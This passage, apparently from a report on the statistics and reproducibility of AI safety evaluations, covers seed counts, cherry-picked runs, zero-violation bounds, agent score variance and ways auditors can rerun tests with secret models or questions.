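Training a policy takes far more compute than testing it, though, so training twenty policies and running each for only 25 episodes would be inefficient. If training takes C times as much compute as one test episode, the way to reach a given standard error with the least compute is to test each policy on about (s_ep/s_train) × √C episodes. Wagner's group trained for 20 million steps, and an episode on the Goal task has 1,000, so C is at least 20,000. At C = 20,000, the formula gives about 1,060 episodes. A developer in this position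 should test each policy on about a thousand episodes and use the rest of her compute for more seeds.

### Where the advice on seeds comes from

Much of current practice in reinforcement learning goes back to two groups of researchers. One group, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), worked out how many seeds a comparison of two algorithms needs in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. That number depends on the relative effect size, the true difference between the algorithms divided by the standard deviation between runs. They required an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

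| Relative effect size | Seeds per algorithm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about 100 |
| 1 | about 20 |
| 2 | 5 to 10 |

These are round numbers. In their simulations, 50 seeds were enough to detect an effect of 0.5 in 69% of cases and 100 seeds in 94%. The standard formula gives about 63 seeds for detection in 80% of cases. In the robot example, the measured violation rates of policies tested on 100 episodes have a standard deviation of 5 points (4 from training and 3 from the episodes, which combine as √(4² + 3²)). A 5-point difference between two training methods is therefore an effect of 1 and needs about 20 seeds for each method. Five seeds would be enough only for a difference of roughly 10 points, which is as large as the violation rate.

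Colas and colleagues also checked which statistical tests are reliable with few seeds, using simulated results and 192 real training runs of each of two algorithms. They recommend Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming both groups have the same spread. They warn against using the bootstrap with fewer than 50 runs. The bootstrap draws many new samples from the existing results, with repeats allowed, and measures how much their averages vary. Five runs are too few to represent the range of results the algorithm could produce.

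The same researchers had demonstrated the danger a year earlier in *How Many Random Seeds?*. They compared two sets of five training runs of the same program on HalfCheetah, and both Welch's test (p = 0.031) and the bootstrap test found a significant difference. A 5% significance level allows one such false alarm in 20 comparisons, but with five seeds they measured a rate of around 10% for the bootstrap and somewhat above 5% for Welch's test.

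They suggest a pilot study to estimate the spread of results before choosing the number of seeds. A small pilot can underestimate that spread. In one of their examples, a comparison needs 17 seeds, but a developer whose five pilot runs happened to give similar results would conclude that 7 are enough. They therefore recommend at least 20 pilot runs, more than most published experiments contain in total.

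Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) changed how researchers report results with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games, then repeatedly drew small sets from those runs to see what researchers with only five or ten runs would have reported. The median score, which the field used at the time, varied so much that a reliable figure needed 50 to 100 runs. The published scores had probably ranked two of the algorithms in the wrong order.

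Few laboratories can carry out 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues recommend that researchers keep their handful of runs and report an interval instead of a single number. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. Agarwal's group calculates it with a bootstrap that resamples the runs of all 26 games together, so ten runs of each game provide 260 scores. In their tests, ten runs gave good intervals, while three gave intervals that were too narrow. The warning from Colas's group about the bootstrap still applies to a robot test with a single task, which has no scores from other tasks to include.

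They also recommend the interquartile mean, which discards the best and worst quarter of the scores and averages the rest. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, follows this advice and calculates its intervals from 2,000 resamples. The interquartile mean works well for rewards, where one lucky run can distort an average, but it is a poor choice for safety because it can hide the most dangerous policies. If eight of ten policies have a violation rate of 2% and the other two have 40%, the mean is 9.6%, but the interquartile mean is 2% because it leaves out the two worst policies. For a safety claim, the developer should report every policy's violation rate, which takes one line per seed.

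### The best five of ten

Henderson and colleagues had already complained about papers that report only their best runs. The effect is easy to calculate. Say a developer trains ten policies, tests each on 100 episodes, and counts these violations:

2, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11, 12, 14, 15, 18.

Suppose a researcher tests a method ten times and the average result is 10%, where lower is safer. If she reports only the best five results, the average falls to 6%. Those five also lie closer together than all ten, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.6% to 9.4% and excludes the full average of 10%. The method then looks both safer and more predictable than it is. When results are normally distributed, choosing the best five of ten improves the average by about 0.74 standard deviations, so methods with more variable results gain the most.

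Rerunning the developer's five seeds will not reveal any of this, because in the same container and on similar hardware they should give about 6% again. If the auditor trains policies from fresh seeds, she can expect about 10%, because those seeds were not selected. But five new policies may be too few. If they average 10% with the usual spread, comparing them with the developer's figure gives p ≈ 0.17, and she could easily put the difference down to chance. Twenty policies with the same average and spread give p ≈ 0.03.

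Colas and colleagues remark in a footnote that the random seed is not a hyperparameter. A developer can tune the learning rate and recommend the value she found, but a seed that worked well in one run is no use to someone training a new robot. Agarwal's group found a related form of selection in CURL, one of the five Atari algorithms it studied, whose published scores were calculated by taking a maximum over evaluations. When the group scored an older algorithm the same way, that algorithm did far better than CURL.

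If the claim concerns one policy, a developer is right to train ten and put the safest in the warehouse. She must then test it again on new episodes, because part of its good score was luck. In the example, real differences between policies account for 64% of the variance (4² out of 5²). The policy with a measured rate of 2% is 8 points below the average of 10%, and about 64% of that gap is likely to be real, so its true violation rate is probably nearer 5%.

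### Zero violations

The standard error is useless when nothing has gone wrong. With a measured rate of zero, p(1 − p) is also zero, and the formula implies perfect certainty. The better approach is to find the highest true rate at which a clean record would still be reasonably likely. A policy with violation rate p completes n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

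p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

Zero violations in 1,000 episodes therefore give a 95% upper bound of about 0.3% on the violation rate. With the developer's 200 episodes, the bound is about 1.5%, so her result is compatible with a robot that hits something in one trip out of 70. To lower the bound to 0.1%, she would need about 3,000 episodes without a violation.

The same reasoning applies to training methods. If a developer trains five policies and finds none of them dangerous, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of dangerous policies is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%. Getting the bound below 5% would take 59 policies with no dangerous one among them. Most developers cannot train enough policies to show that a method almost never produces a dangerous one, so they would do better to claim less and test each policy before using it.

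### Two counts that differ

Suppose a robot never enters a hazard in the developer's 1,000 episodes, but the auditor runs the same policy for 1,000 new episodes and counts four violations. The claim that the robot never enters a hazard is false. It is less clear whether the underlying violation rate differed between the two sets of runs.

Fisher's exact test can check whether two violation counts differ by more than chance, without assuming that the counts follow a bell curve. Consider a case where the auditor finds four violations and the developer finds none, over the same number of episodes. If the true rate is the same on both sides, each violation is equally likely to fall on either side, so the chance that all four fall on the auditor's side is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. A two-sided test also counts the opposite case, in which all four fall on the developer's side, so p is about 0.12 and the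 difference could well be due to chance.

| Violations in the auditor's 1,000 episodes | p, against none in the developer's 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.03 |

The test assumes that the auditor uses fresh seeds. If she reruns the developer's own episodes, the two counts are not independent, and she should compare the results episode by episode. If she then finds a violation in an episode where the developer found none, the difference needs an explanation, whatever the p-value.

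A p-value above 0.05 means only that the data are too weak to rule out chance, though many people misread it as confirmation that two results agree. With 100 episodes on each side, five violations against none give p ≈ 0.06, although 5% would be a terrible rate for a warehouse robot. If p > 0.05 counted as agreement, a developer could make agreement more likely by asking for a smaller test. Larger tests can also miss real differences. With 1,000 episodes on each side and a true violation rate of 0.4% on the auditor's machine, the auditor has only about a 21% chance of seeing the six violations she needs for a significant result.

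*How Many Random Seeds?* compares two versions of a training algorithm that differ in how they add random exploration. With five seeds per version, Welch's test gave p = 0.1. The paper calculates that a test of this size would about half the time miss a difference as large as the one measured. With ten seeds per version, p fell to 0.004.

### Setting the tolerance first

Unlike an ordinary significance test, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the results differ. The two sides first agree on a tolerance, the largest difference they are prepared to ignore. The auditor then calculates a 90% confidence interval for the difference and concludes that the results agree only if the whole interval lies within the tolerance. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests at 5% each, one to rule out a result that is too high and one to rule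 out a result that is too low.

In the table, the developer measures a violation rate of 10.0% and the auditor 11.5%, with a tolerance of 3 points.

| Episodes on each side | Ordinary test | 90% interval for the difference | Verdict of the equivalence test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | p = 0.28 | −0.8 to 3.8 points | Not shown to agree |
| 4,000 | p = 0.03 | 0.4 to 2.6 points | Agree within the tolerance |

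With 1,000 episodes, the ordinary test detects no difference, but the true difference could be as large as 3.8 points. With 4,000, the auditor can be fairly sure that a difference exists and that it is too small to matter. Relying on the ordinary test alone would lead to the wrong practical conclusion in both cases.

Showing that two results agree takes many runs. If the true rates are identical at 10%, each side needs about 1,700 episodes for an 80% chance of showing agreement within 3 points. A claim about the training method needs nearly 50 seeds per side, with 100 episodes per seed. With only five seeds per side, the interval extends almost 6 points in each direction, so even two identical averages would not show agreement within 3 points.

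The tolerance should depend on how a difference in results would affect the decision to use the robot. If a violation rate of 13% instead of 10% would change that decision, a tolerance of 3 points is too wide. A tolerance based on the spread of the developer's results would reward her for a noisy experiment. Like the rest of the manifest, the tolerance has to be set before the auditor starts.

For rare violations, a limit on the rate itself is simpler than a tolerance for the difference. The developer could add these lines to her manifest:

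```yaml
agreement:
  fresh_episodes: 1000
  seeds: chosen_by_auditor
  violation_rate: "95% upper bound below 1%"
  maximum_violations: 4
```

Four violations in 1,000 episodes give an upper bound of about 0.9%, and five give slightly more than 1%, so a policy passes with at most four. Under this rule, a policy with a true violation rate of 1% passes about 3% of the time, while one at 0.1% almost always passes. A policy at 0.4% passes 63% of the time, so its developer may prefer to pay for more episodes. The rule replaces a claim of zero violations, which no finite test can support, with an upper bound on the violation rate.

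### Agents that take a different route each time

Language-model agents have no training seeds in this sense, because the evaluator normally tests one finished model, but their results still vary from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured this variation in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three open-weight models, each at two temperature settings and with two scaffolds (another word for harnesses), and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempted bug fixes.

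Within each combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, although nothing had changed between runs. The standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. If a developer runs the benchmark once and reports an improvement of 2 or 3 points, that improvement may be due to chance alone.

Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the spread, and often increased it slightly. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the average score with one scaffold fell from 31.4% to 20.4%. An auditor who chooses temperature zero for reproducibility may therefore be testing a much weaker agent than the one people use. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens and then continued with "Let me search" in one run and "Let me check" in the other. The model put its change in the wrong place and failed in the first run, but fixed the bug in the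 second.

To detect a difference Δ between two agents with an 80% chance at the 5% level, each needs about

n = 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

runs of the whole benchmark, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. At the median spread of 1.5 points, a 2-point difference takes 9 runs each and a 1-point difference takes 36. For differences of 5 points or more, the formula often gives one or two runs, but that works only if somebody has already measured the spread.

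A steady average can also hide unstable behaviour on individual tasks. *SWE-agent* (2024), which introduced an early agent of this kind, reports six runs with scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. Yet the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once across those runs, so it solved partly different tasks each time. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, describes a task on which the same model's score ranged from 0 to 0.679 between runs, although the evaluators reset the software to the same state each time.

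Two measures describe this variation. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For DeepSWE-preview with the other scaffold, Bjarnason and colleagues report a single-attempt rate of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. In their summary, they give the gap between best and worst case as up to 24.9 points, but these pass@5 and pass^5 figures are 37.4 points apart. The choice of measure depends on the claim. An auditor should look at pass@k for a simulated cyberattack, because an attacker can try again and needs only one success, and at pass^k for a task like handling customers' money, where every attempt must succeed.

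Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) adds a practical reason to repeat each task. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, users can avoid giving it those tasks. They can't do this if it fails on different tasks each time, even though both kinds of agent can have the same average score. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times, enough to tell these two patterns apart but far too few to measure a rare failure on any single task.

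### These tasks or all such tasks

More runs reduce the uncertainty about a model's performance on the tasks in a benchmark, but a safety claim usually extends to tasks outside it. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy is its performance on all the questions of the same kind that might have been in the set.

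The formula for seeds and episodes applies here too, with tasks in place of seeds and repeated attempts in place of episodes. In the Bjarnason study, the model Devstral-2 solved an average of 63.5% of the 500 tasks, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. Averaging ten runs reduces the standard error for those 500 tasks from 1.1 points to about 0.3. If the tasks are a random sample from a larger set, the standard error for that larger set is about 2.2 points after one run and still 1.9 after ten. It would be larger if many tasks came from the same software project and resembled one another.

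So the two sides can disagree about significance even if neither has made an arithmetical mistake. According to NIST's *New Report*, the announcement of AI 800-3, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. An auditor who reruns the same tasks should use the narrower interval, the one for benchmark accuracy, because both sides share those tasks. If she writes new tasks, which counts as replication, she needs the wider interval for generalised accuracy.

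Keller and colleagues recommend a generalised linear mixed model, which estimates the abilities of the tested models and the difficulty of the questions together. In its simplest form,

log-odds of a correct answer = ability of the model − difficulty of the question,

where the difficulties come from a common bell-shaped distribution. They applied this approach to 22 language models on three benchmarks, and it often gave narrower intervals than simple averages did. It can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. On two sets of reasoning problems, a group of models averaged roughly 83% on both, but they answered individual questions about tables more consistently than individual questions about logical validity.

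The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, which evaluators can only partly check. The approach also works poorly for very safe systems. If a model never breaks a rule in any task, an ordinary fit has no failures from which to estimate the difficulties, so the 3/n bound is more useful.

When both sides run the same tasks, checking that their scores agree within a set tolerance takes few runs. With a spread of 1.5 points between runs, about five runs of the benchmark per side give an 80% chance of showing agreement within 3 points if the agents are equally good. A few more are needed if the spread has to be estimated from the same runs. Both sides also need the same resource limits, because changing these alone moved Anthropic's Terminal-Bench scores by 6 points.

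## How an outsider reruns a safety evaluation, including one with secret parts

An auditor who doubts a safety result can check it in several ways, most of which take far less work than repeating the whole experiment. For the robot that never hit a hazard, she can recount the violations in the developer's log, run the finished policy again, train new policies from scratch, or write her own version of the test. It makes sense to start with the log, because if the count there is wrong, she can send the report back without running anything.

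Rerunning an evaluation this way requires the developer to hand everything over, but companies rarely give outsiders the weights of a leading language model. Auditors also have good reason to hide their test questions from companies that might train on them. An outsider can still check a test with secret parts, but she has to trust somebody to do so.

### Four checks in order of cost

| Check | What the auditor needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
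|---|---|---|---|
| Recount the violations | Logs and scoring rules | Wrong totals, missing episodes, a faulty scorer | Logs that the developer invented or altered |
| Rerun the fixed policy | The policy and the images as well | Results that this policy does not produce; lucky seeds, if she picks new ones | Errors in the simulator; other training seeds |
| Retrain | Training code, all settings and a lot of computing time | Hand-picked training seeds, unrecorded settings | Errors in the shared code |
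| Rewrite the experiment | An exact description of the claim | Errors in the developer's code, and results that depend on its details | Whether the task resembles the real warehouse |

Recounting takes seconds, and the auditor can use her own scorer if she has a full log. Recounting also works for events that nobody can repeat, such as a collision in a real warehouse.

Rerunning the policy takes almost as little computing time. At DeepMind's 445 frames a second, a thousand fresh episodes of 1,000 steps would take about 37 minutes. The auditor needs to retrain the policy only if the claim concerns the training method. At the same speed, one training run of 20 million steps, the length Wagner's group used, would take 12.5 hours of simulation, plus the time to update the network. Twenty seeds would take one machine more than ten days.

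Rewriting the experiment can take an expert weeks, and if the original and rewritten programs give different results, the auditor can't tell from that alone which one is wrong. The auditor can save time by rewriting only the scorer.

An auditor checks a language-model agent in much the same order. She skips the retraining check, because hardly anyone outside a few companies can afford to retrain a leading model, and she writes new tasks instead of using a new simulator.

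### Replaying recorded actions

Between recounting and rerunning there is a useful intermediate check, which needs the simulator but not the policy. Suppose a simulator is deterministic, meaning that the same starting state and the same actions always lead to the same result. A log then needs to contain only

(settings, s₀, a₀, a₁, …, aₙ),

where the settings include the simulator's random seed, s₀ is the starting state and a₀ to aₙ are the actions. Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss (2022), in *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, call this a minimal trace. A checker feeds the actions back into the simulator, which recalculates every sensor reading, reward and cost.

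A million steps of the Atari game Pong, with an image for each step, took about 95 gigabytes as a full log and 7.5 megabytes as a minimal trace. The saving depends on how much larger the observations are than the actions. For BipedalWalker, a two-legged figure with 24 sensor readings and several motors, the trace was only 2.9 times smaller than the full log. The wheeled robot's actions are two numbers per step, so its 200 episodes would fit into about 3 megabytes.

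Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues recorded whole training runs, so a checker can confirm a published learning curve without training anything. Replaying a run took between 0.7% and 22% of the original training time, depending on the task, mainly because a computer can replay many episodes at once. The checker can also calculate figures the paper left out, such as a median instead of an average. A safety auditor could count the violations during training.

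Replay fails if the simulator is not fully deterministic. In BipedalWalker, 5 out of 100 replays gave a different result because of rounding errors, although the researchers ran all their experiments on one machine. The other ten environments replayed perfectly. An auditor with a different processor may see more failures. At a 5% failure rate, an honest developer's 200 robot episodes would produce about ten mismatches. If the developer also saves the simulator's complete state every 50 steps or so, the auditor can restart from the last saved state and see whether the difference is tiny or the log is wrong. Replay also fails with a different version of the simulator, and it can't recreate a run on a physical robot.

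A successful replay shows that these actions avoid the hazards, but not that the policy chose them. A person with a joystick could have produced the same trace. The leaderboard for the racing game TrackMania has the same problem. It stores each player's actions and replays them to verify the time, but some players use software to assemble a perfect run. The stored replays help to detect these players.

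If the auditor has the policy, she can also check, with little extra work, whether it chooses the recorded actions. At each step of the replay, she gives the policy the recalculated sensor readings and compares its choice with the recorded action. The simulator always follows the recorded action, so a rounding difference in the policy at one step does not affect the next. This avoids much of the divergence that makes ordinary reruns on different hardware hard to compare. The check works best when the policy always takes its most likely action. If the policy samples its actions instead, the developer also has to record the random numbers it used.

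The method should carry over to some agent evaluations. An auditor can run an agent's recorded commands in a fresh container and check whether they produce the same files, without paying to run the model again. This check doesn't work when a command depends on the time of day or downloads a page that has since changed.

### From available files to a confirmed result

A rerun can finish and print the expected message without proving anything. Chen (2026), in *From Runnable to Verifiable*, measured how often this happens in research where language models or agents reproduce known security vulnerabilities. Like tests of an AI system's hacking ability, this research uses a vulnerable program in a container, an attack on it, and a script that checks whether the attack worked.

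Chen distinguishes four stages. An artefact, meaning the code and data that accompany a paper, is available if anyone can download it. It is runnable if it completes its workflow on a clean machine with at most small repairs to the software environment. It is signal-producing if the run gives some sign that the attack worked, such as a crash. The result is confirmed if that sign matches the published description of the vulnerability, is absent when harmless input replaces the attack, and disappears after the official fix is installed.

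| Stage | What Chen examined | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| Available | 104 papers from 2023 to 2026 | 59 (57%) |
| Runnable without changes | 18 of the available artefacts | 10 (56%) |
| Runnable after small repairs | The same 18 | 11 (61%) |
| Signal-producing | 87 runs of one benchmark | 34 (39%) |
| Sign matches the description | Those 34 | 23 (68%) |
| Sign disappears after the fix | 30 cases | 10 (33%) |

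The artefacts that didn't run often lacked a list of the libraries they needed, or depended on outside services and datasets. Where repair was possible, installing what was missing took a median of 42 seconds.

The last three rows come from a single benchmark of 102 cases, each with its own Docker set-up. In 58 cases, the script contained the identifier of a different vulnerability from the one named on its folder. Some of these scripts actually attacked the wrong vulnerability, and rerunning them in their containers would repeat the mistake.

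A scoring script can report false successes and false failures. In one test of an attack on the encryption library OpenSSL, the script caused a crash by passing an empty value to a function, and the crash looked like a successful attack. That input crashes any version of the library, including the fixed one. The code contained the comment "simulate vulnerability". In another case, an attack on the logging software Log4j worked, but the script reported a failure because it looked for a marker file that nothing had created.

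Chen also compared the scripts' output with the results after the fix in 30 cases. The scripts reported success in 17 cases, but in 11 of those the sign was still there after the fix. The sign disappeared in ten cases, as it should for a real attack, and the scripts had reported success in only six of them. The scripts therefore had a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 45%, with wide 95% confidence intervals of 31–83% and 26–66%, respectively.

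The scripts may be somewhat better than these figures suggest. For some cases on outdated Linux systems, the package source no longer offered a fix, so the supposedly fixed version may still have been vulnerable. If so, the sign should still appear, but Chen counts its appearance against the script.

Only two of the 34 cases with a sign of success passed every check. Of the other 32, which were not necessarily false, 25 failed at least one check and seven lacked a verdict on at least one, for example because nobody could build a fixed version, according to the paper's table of individual cases. Chen calls the results exploratory, since one benchmark may be worse than most. Chen also took a first look at CVE-Bench, which tests AI agents' ability to attack web applications. It came with an official solution for only one of its 40 challenges, and that solution failed the benchmark's own grader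 when Chen ran it.

The auditor can use both of Chen's controls in the robot test. If she removes all the hazards from the simulator, the violation count should be zero. If it isn't, the scorer is reacting to something other than the hazards. She can also give the scorer a recorded collision and a near miss, and check that it counts only the collision.

### Reruns by institutes and conference reviewers

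*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that the international network of government AI safety institutes has published three joint exercises in testing AI models: a pilot in November 2024, one on languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and one on agents in July 2025. The United States took part in only the first two, and the study found no later published exercise. The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

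These exercises compare the institutes' methods rather than check a developer's claim. NIST reports that in the pilot, members tested the same model on two evaluation platforms, Inspect and Moonshot, and documented their approaches so they could discuss how differences in method affected the results. This can reveal differences that a rerun on one platform would miss. The members also debugged their code together, which is a good way to find mistakes but makes the final results less independent, because teams that fix their programs until their results agree may end up sharing an error.

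Some of the participants listed in a joint test may not have run it. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise on how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Institutes or government offices from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. In the exercise on agents, only three members ran the cybersecurity tests. One of them was the EU's AI Office (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* therefore records separately, for each institute and exercise, who had authority over the design and who ran the models. An auditor who cites a joint test as independent confirmation should make the same distinction.

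Academic reviewers check artefacts too. ARCH-COMP, a competition for tools that verify control systems mathematically, and HSCC, a conference in the same field, both have repeatability checks. ACM has separate badges for artefacts that are available, artefacts that reviewers have examined, and results that someone has validated. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers can show proprietary artefacts to ACM's reviewers without publishing them. Readers then have to trust the reviewers, which may be enough for a conference paper, but a company with a valuable model may not want to share the model even with reviewers.

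### Who sees what when part of the test is secret

Developers protect their models because they are valuable and a thief could misuse them. Auditors also protect their test questions, because a developer who has seen them can train a model for the test and because some questions, such as those about biological weapons, are themselves dangerous. Ways of rerunning an evaluation differ in which of these secrets they protect and from whom.

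| Arrangement | Who sees what | Who must be trusted | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor queries the model remotely | The developer can see the questions; the auditor sees the answers | The developer, to provide the right model | Which model answered |
| The model goes to a sealed test site | The site has access to both; the developer sees only scores | The site, to keep both secret and test correctly | Whether customers get the same model |
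| The auditor's container goes to the developer | The developer can see the whole test; the auditor sees what the developer sends back | The developer, to run the test unchanged | Whether the results come from that test and that model |
| Both go into protected hardware | Neither side sees the other's secret; both see the score | The maker of the hardware | Whether the test is sound; what lies behind the score |
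| The developer supplies a cryptographic proof | The developer sees the test; the auditor sees the result but not the weights | The proof method and its software | Whether the test is sound |

Outside evaluators usually access models remotely today. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) distinguishes three levels of access. With black-box access, evaluators send questions and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words, and white-box access lets them see the full internal state and retrain the model. Black-box access is enough to repeat someone else's test, provided the same version of the model stays available after its successor comes out. Outsiders can then do their own runs, so a developer can't simply report its best ones.

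An evaluator also needs enough time and enough queries. UK AISI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models, had less than a week to examine Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release. Evaluators who have to use a model's commercial version face limits on queries, which can leave them with too few runs for a statistically significant result.

#### A sealed test site

At a sealed test site, a neutral host runs developers' models on data the developers never see. NIST started such a programme, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), in July 2026. According to NIST (2026), data owners submit a task and a dataset that others cannot access, and developers submit models. NIST then runs the models and publishes the scores with a measure of uncertainty.

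AITE doesn't test safety yet. In all three of its initial tests, described in NIST's *AITE Overview*, a model has to interpret images. One test uses 641 measurements of quantum dots, tiny semiconductor structures that can hold single electrons. Another uses 10,000 pictures of genome data, and the third uses 3,000 sets of images for spotting public safety emergencies. NIST plans to extend the quantum dot test towards models that tune the devices themselves, so it may eventually become a control task.

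In mid-August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed only one entry, "Example Model 1". That model is open source, so we can learn little from its results about how the site would handle a company's secret model.

Secrecy depends heavily on how developers submit their models. NIST's *FAQs* require a model to "adhere to the API", the programme's software interface, but leave open whether the developer sends the weights, a container or a connection to her own server. Everything can stay inside the site if she sends the weights or a container, but with a connection to her server, every test item leaves the site, which amounts to remote access. NIST promises to protect data and models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government information that isn't classified.

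A container image suits a sealed site well, because the host can keep a copy and repeat the test later. The organisers of the AI Driving Olympics tested participants' driving programs in much this way. However, the developer has to accept a score from a test she cannot inspect, so neither she nor the public can find errors in the host's scorer. The host could reduce this problem by publishing its scoring code and a few sample questions, without revealing the rest of the test.

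#### Sending the test to the developer

The auditor can instead package the test as a container for the developer to run on its own machines. This arrangement is the easiest for a cautious developer to accept because the model never leaves the company. MORF, a platform for research on online courses, works the same way, but it protects student data instead of a model.

A container doesn't hide the auditor's secret files from a developer who runs it. It can protect the host machine from the program inside, but whoever controls the machine can read every file in the image. Encrypting the image doesn't help, because the developer needs the key to run it. The developer could also change the scorer, run the test on a safer model, or run it ten times and send back the best result.

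For control tasks, minimal traces remove much of this difficulty. The auditor sends the seeds just before the run and asks for the recorded actions soon afterwards. She then replays them in her own simulator and counts the violations, without seeing the policy. The developer can't fake a collision-free run by editing the scores, since the auditor recalculates them. The developer could still use a different policy, or search for safe actions by trial and error, so the deadline should be short. The developer could also sign a statement of the policy's hash before the run, which would let the auditor check the policy later if the robot causes an accident.

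#### Protected hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a part of the computer whose memory is encrypted and which even the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use an enclave as neutral ground between a developer and an auditor. The test proceeds as follows:

1. The enclave starts from a published image and creates an encryption key. The hardware signs a statement that contains the image's hash and the public half of the key.
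2. The developer and the auditor check that the hash belongs to an image they accept. Each then encrypts her part, the model or the test, so that only the enclave can read it.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall score.
4. The hardware signs a second statement, which links the score to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data. The enclave publishes this statement in a public log.

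The auditor uses a digest to check which image she has received and the signed statement to check which image a remote machine actually ran. The protocol can also cover the model's later use. When a customer sends a question, an enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one from the audit and attaches a signed statement to the answer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use this after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

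The protocol depends on people being able to tell what is in the published image. Schnabl and colleagues say that anyone can rebuild the test environment from its scripts. But the rebuilt image has the same hash only if the build is reproducible bit for bit, and most of the Docker builds in Solarin's study were not. An auditor who plans to use an enclave therefore has a much stronger reason to aim for a bit-for-bit reproducible build than one who only archives the image.

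The prototype ran on Amazon's cloud servers with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, and answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. It was slow and expensive:

| | Enclave | Ordinary processor, same number of cores | Graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| Accuracy on general-knowledge questions | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |

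By the prices in Schnabl and colleagues' paper, their prototype costs about 48 times as much as using a graphics card. The paper's conclusion gives the figure as 21.7, but that is the cost of an ordinary processor without the enclave, which roughly doubles it. They expect a version with suitable graphics cards to cost only about five times as much as ordinary use, but they have not built one.

The lower accuracy is a more serious problem for a safety test. To save memory, the researchers compressed the model's weights to four bits each, while the version on the graphics card used 16 bits. A compressed model may be less capable than the one customers use, so a test for dangerous abilities could miss some. On a benchmark of toxic conversations, one version produced toxic output in 12 of 500 cases (2.4%) and the other in 13 (2.6%), which is too few toxic cases to rule out a real difference.

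The robot test would be easier to run in an enclave than a language model is. The robot's policy is a small network that runs well on an ordinary processor without compression, so the overhead might be closer to the factor of two between the first two columns. An agent evaluation with several containers and a network connection would be harder, and the prototype handled only single prompts.

Both sides also have to trust Amazon, which makes the hardware and owns the servers. Researchers have found several attacks on protected hardware from other manufacturers. Running the audit on hardware from two manufacturers makes a false score more likely to be noticed, but it doubles the number of places from which the model or the questions could leak. Because the enclave releases only the score, the auditor can't check the logs to find out why it differs from the developer's. She and the developer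 could agree in advance that the enclave will also release some details, such as the number of crashed episodes, but this would slightly reduce secrecy.

#### A proof instead of a rerun

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and ties her to one model without disclosing it. She then runs the test and computes a proof that this model gives these results on these questions. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights, repeating the calculation or trusting a hardware maker.

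Producing the proof takes the developer a lot of computing power. Schnabl and colleagues describe zkML, an existing method for machine learning, as orders of magnitude slower than their own approach. Charnock and colleagues think proofs and enclaves both need to handle large calculations more efficiently and become easier to run before companies can use them reliably at scale. Enclaves, for instance, still require all parties to be online at the same time.

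For the robot test, the developer would have to prove that the policy made each of its 200,000 decisions and that the simulator computed every step of the physics. In principle, the auditor could recalculate the physics by replaying the recorded actions, and the proof would only have to show that the committed policy chose them. Because the policy is small, such proofs are likely to become practical first for this kind of test.

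### Making the claim fit the evidence

None of these arrangements suits every test. A developer may refuse to show anyone the most dangerous material, and an auditor then has to decide how much weight to give the result. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for handling this in papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Authors would list every safety claim about a frontier model (one of the most capable models) and assign each to one of three tiers.

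By default, evaluators publish the questions, code, scoring rules, exact model version and instructions for repeating the test. They may then draw the usual conclusions from their results.

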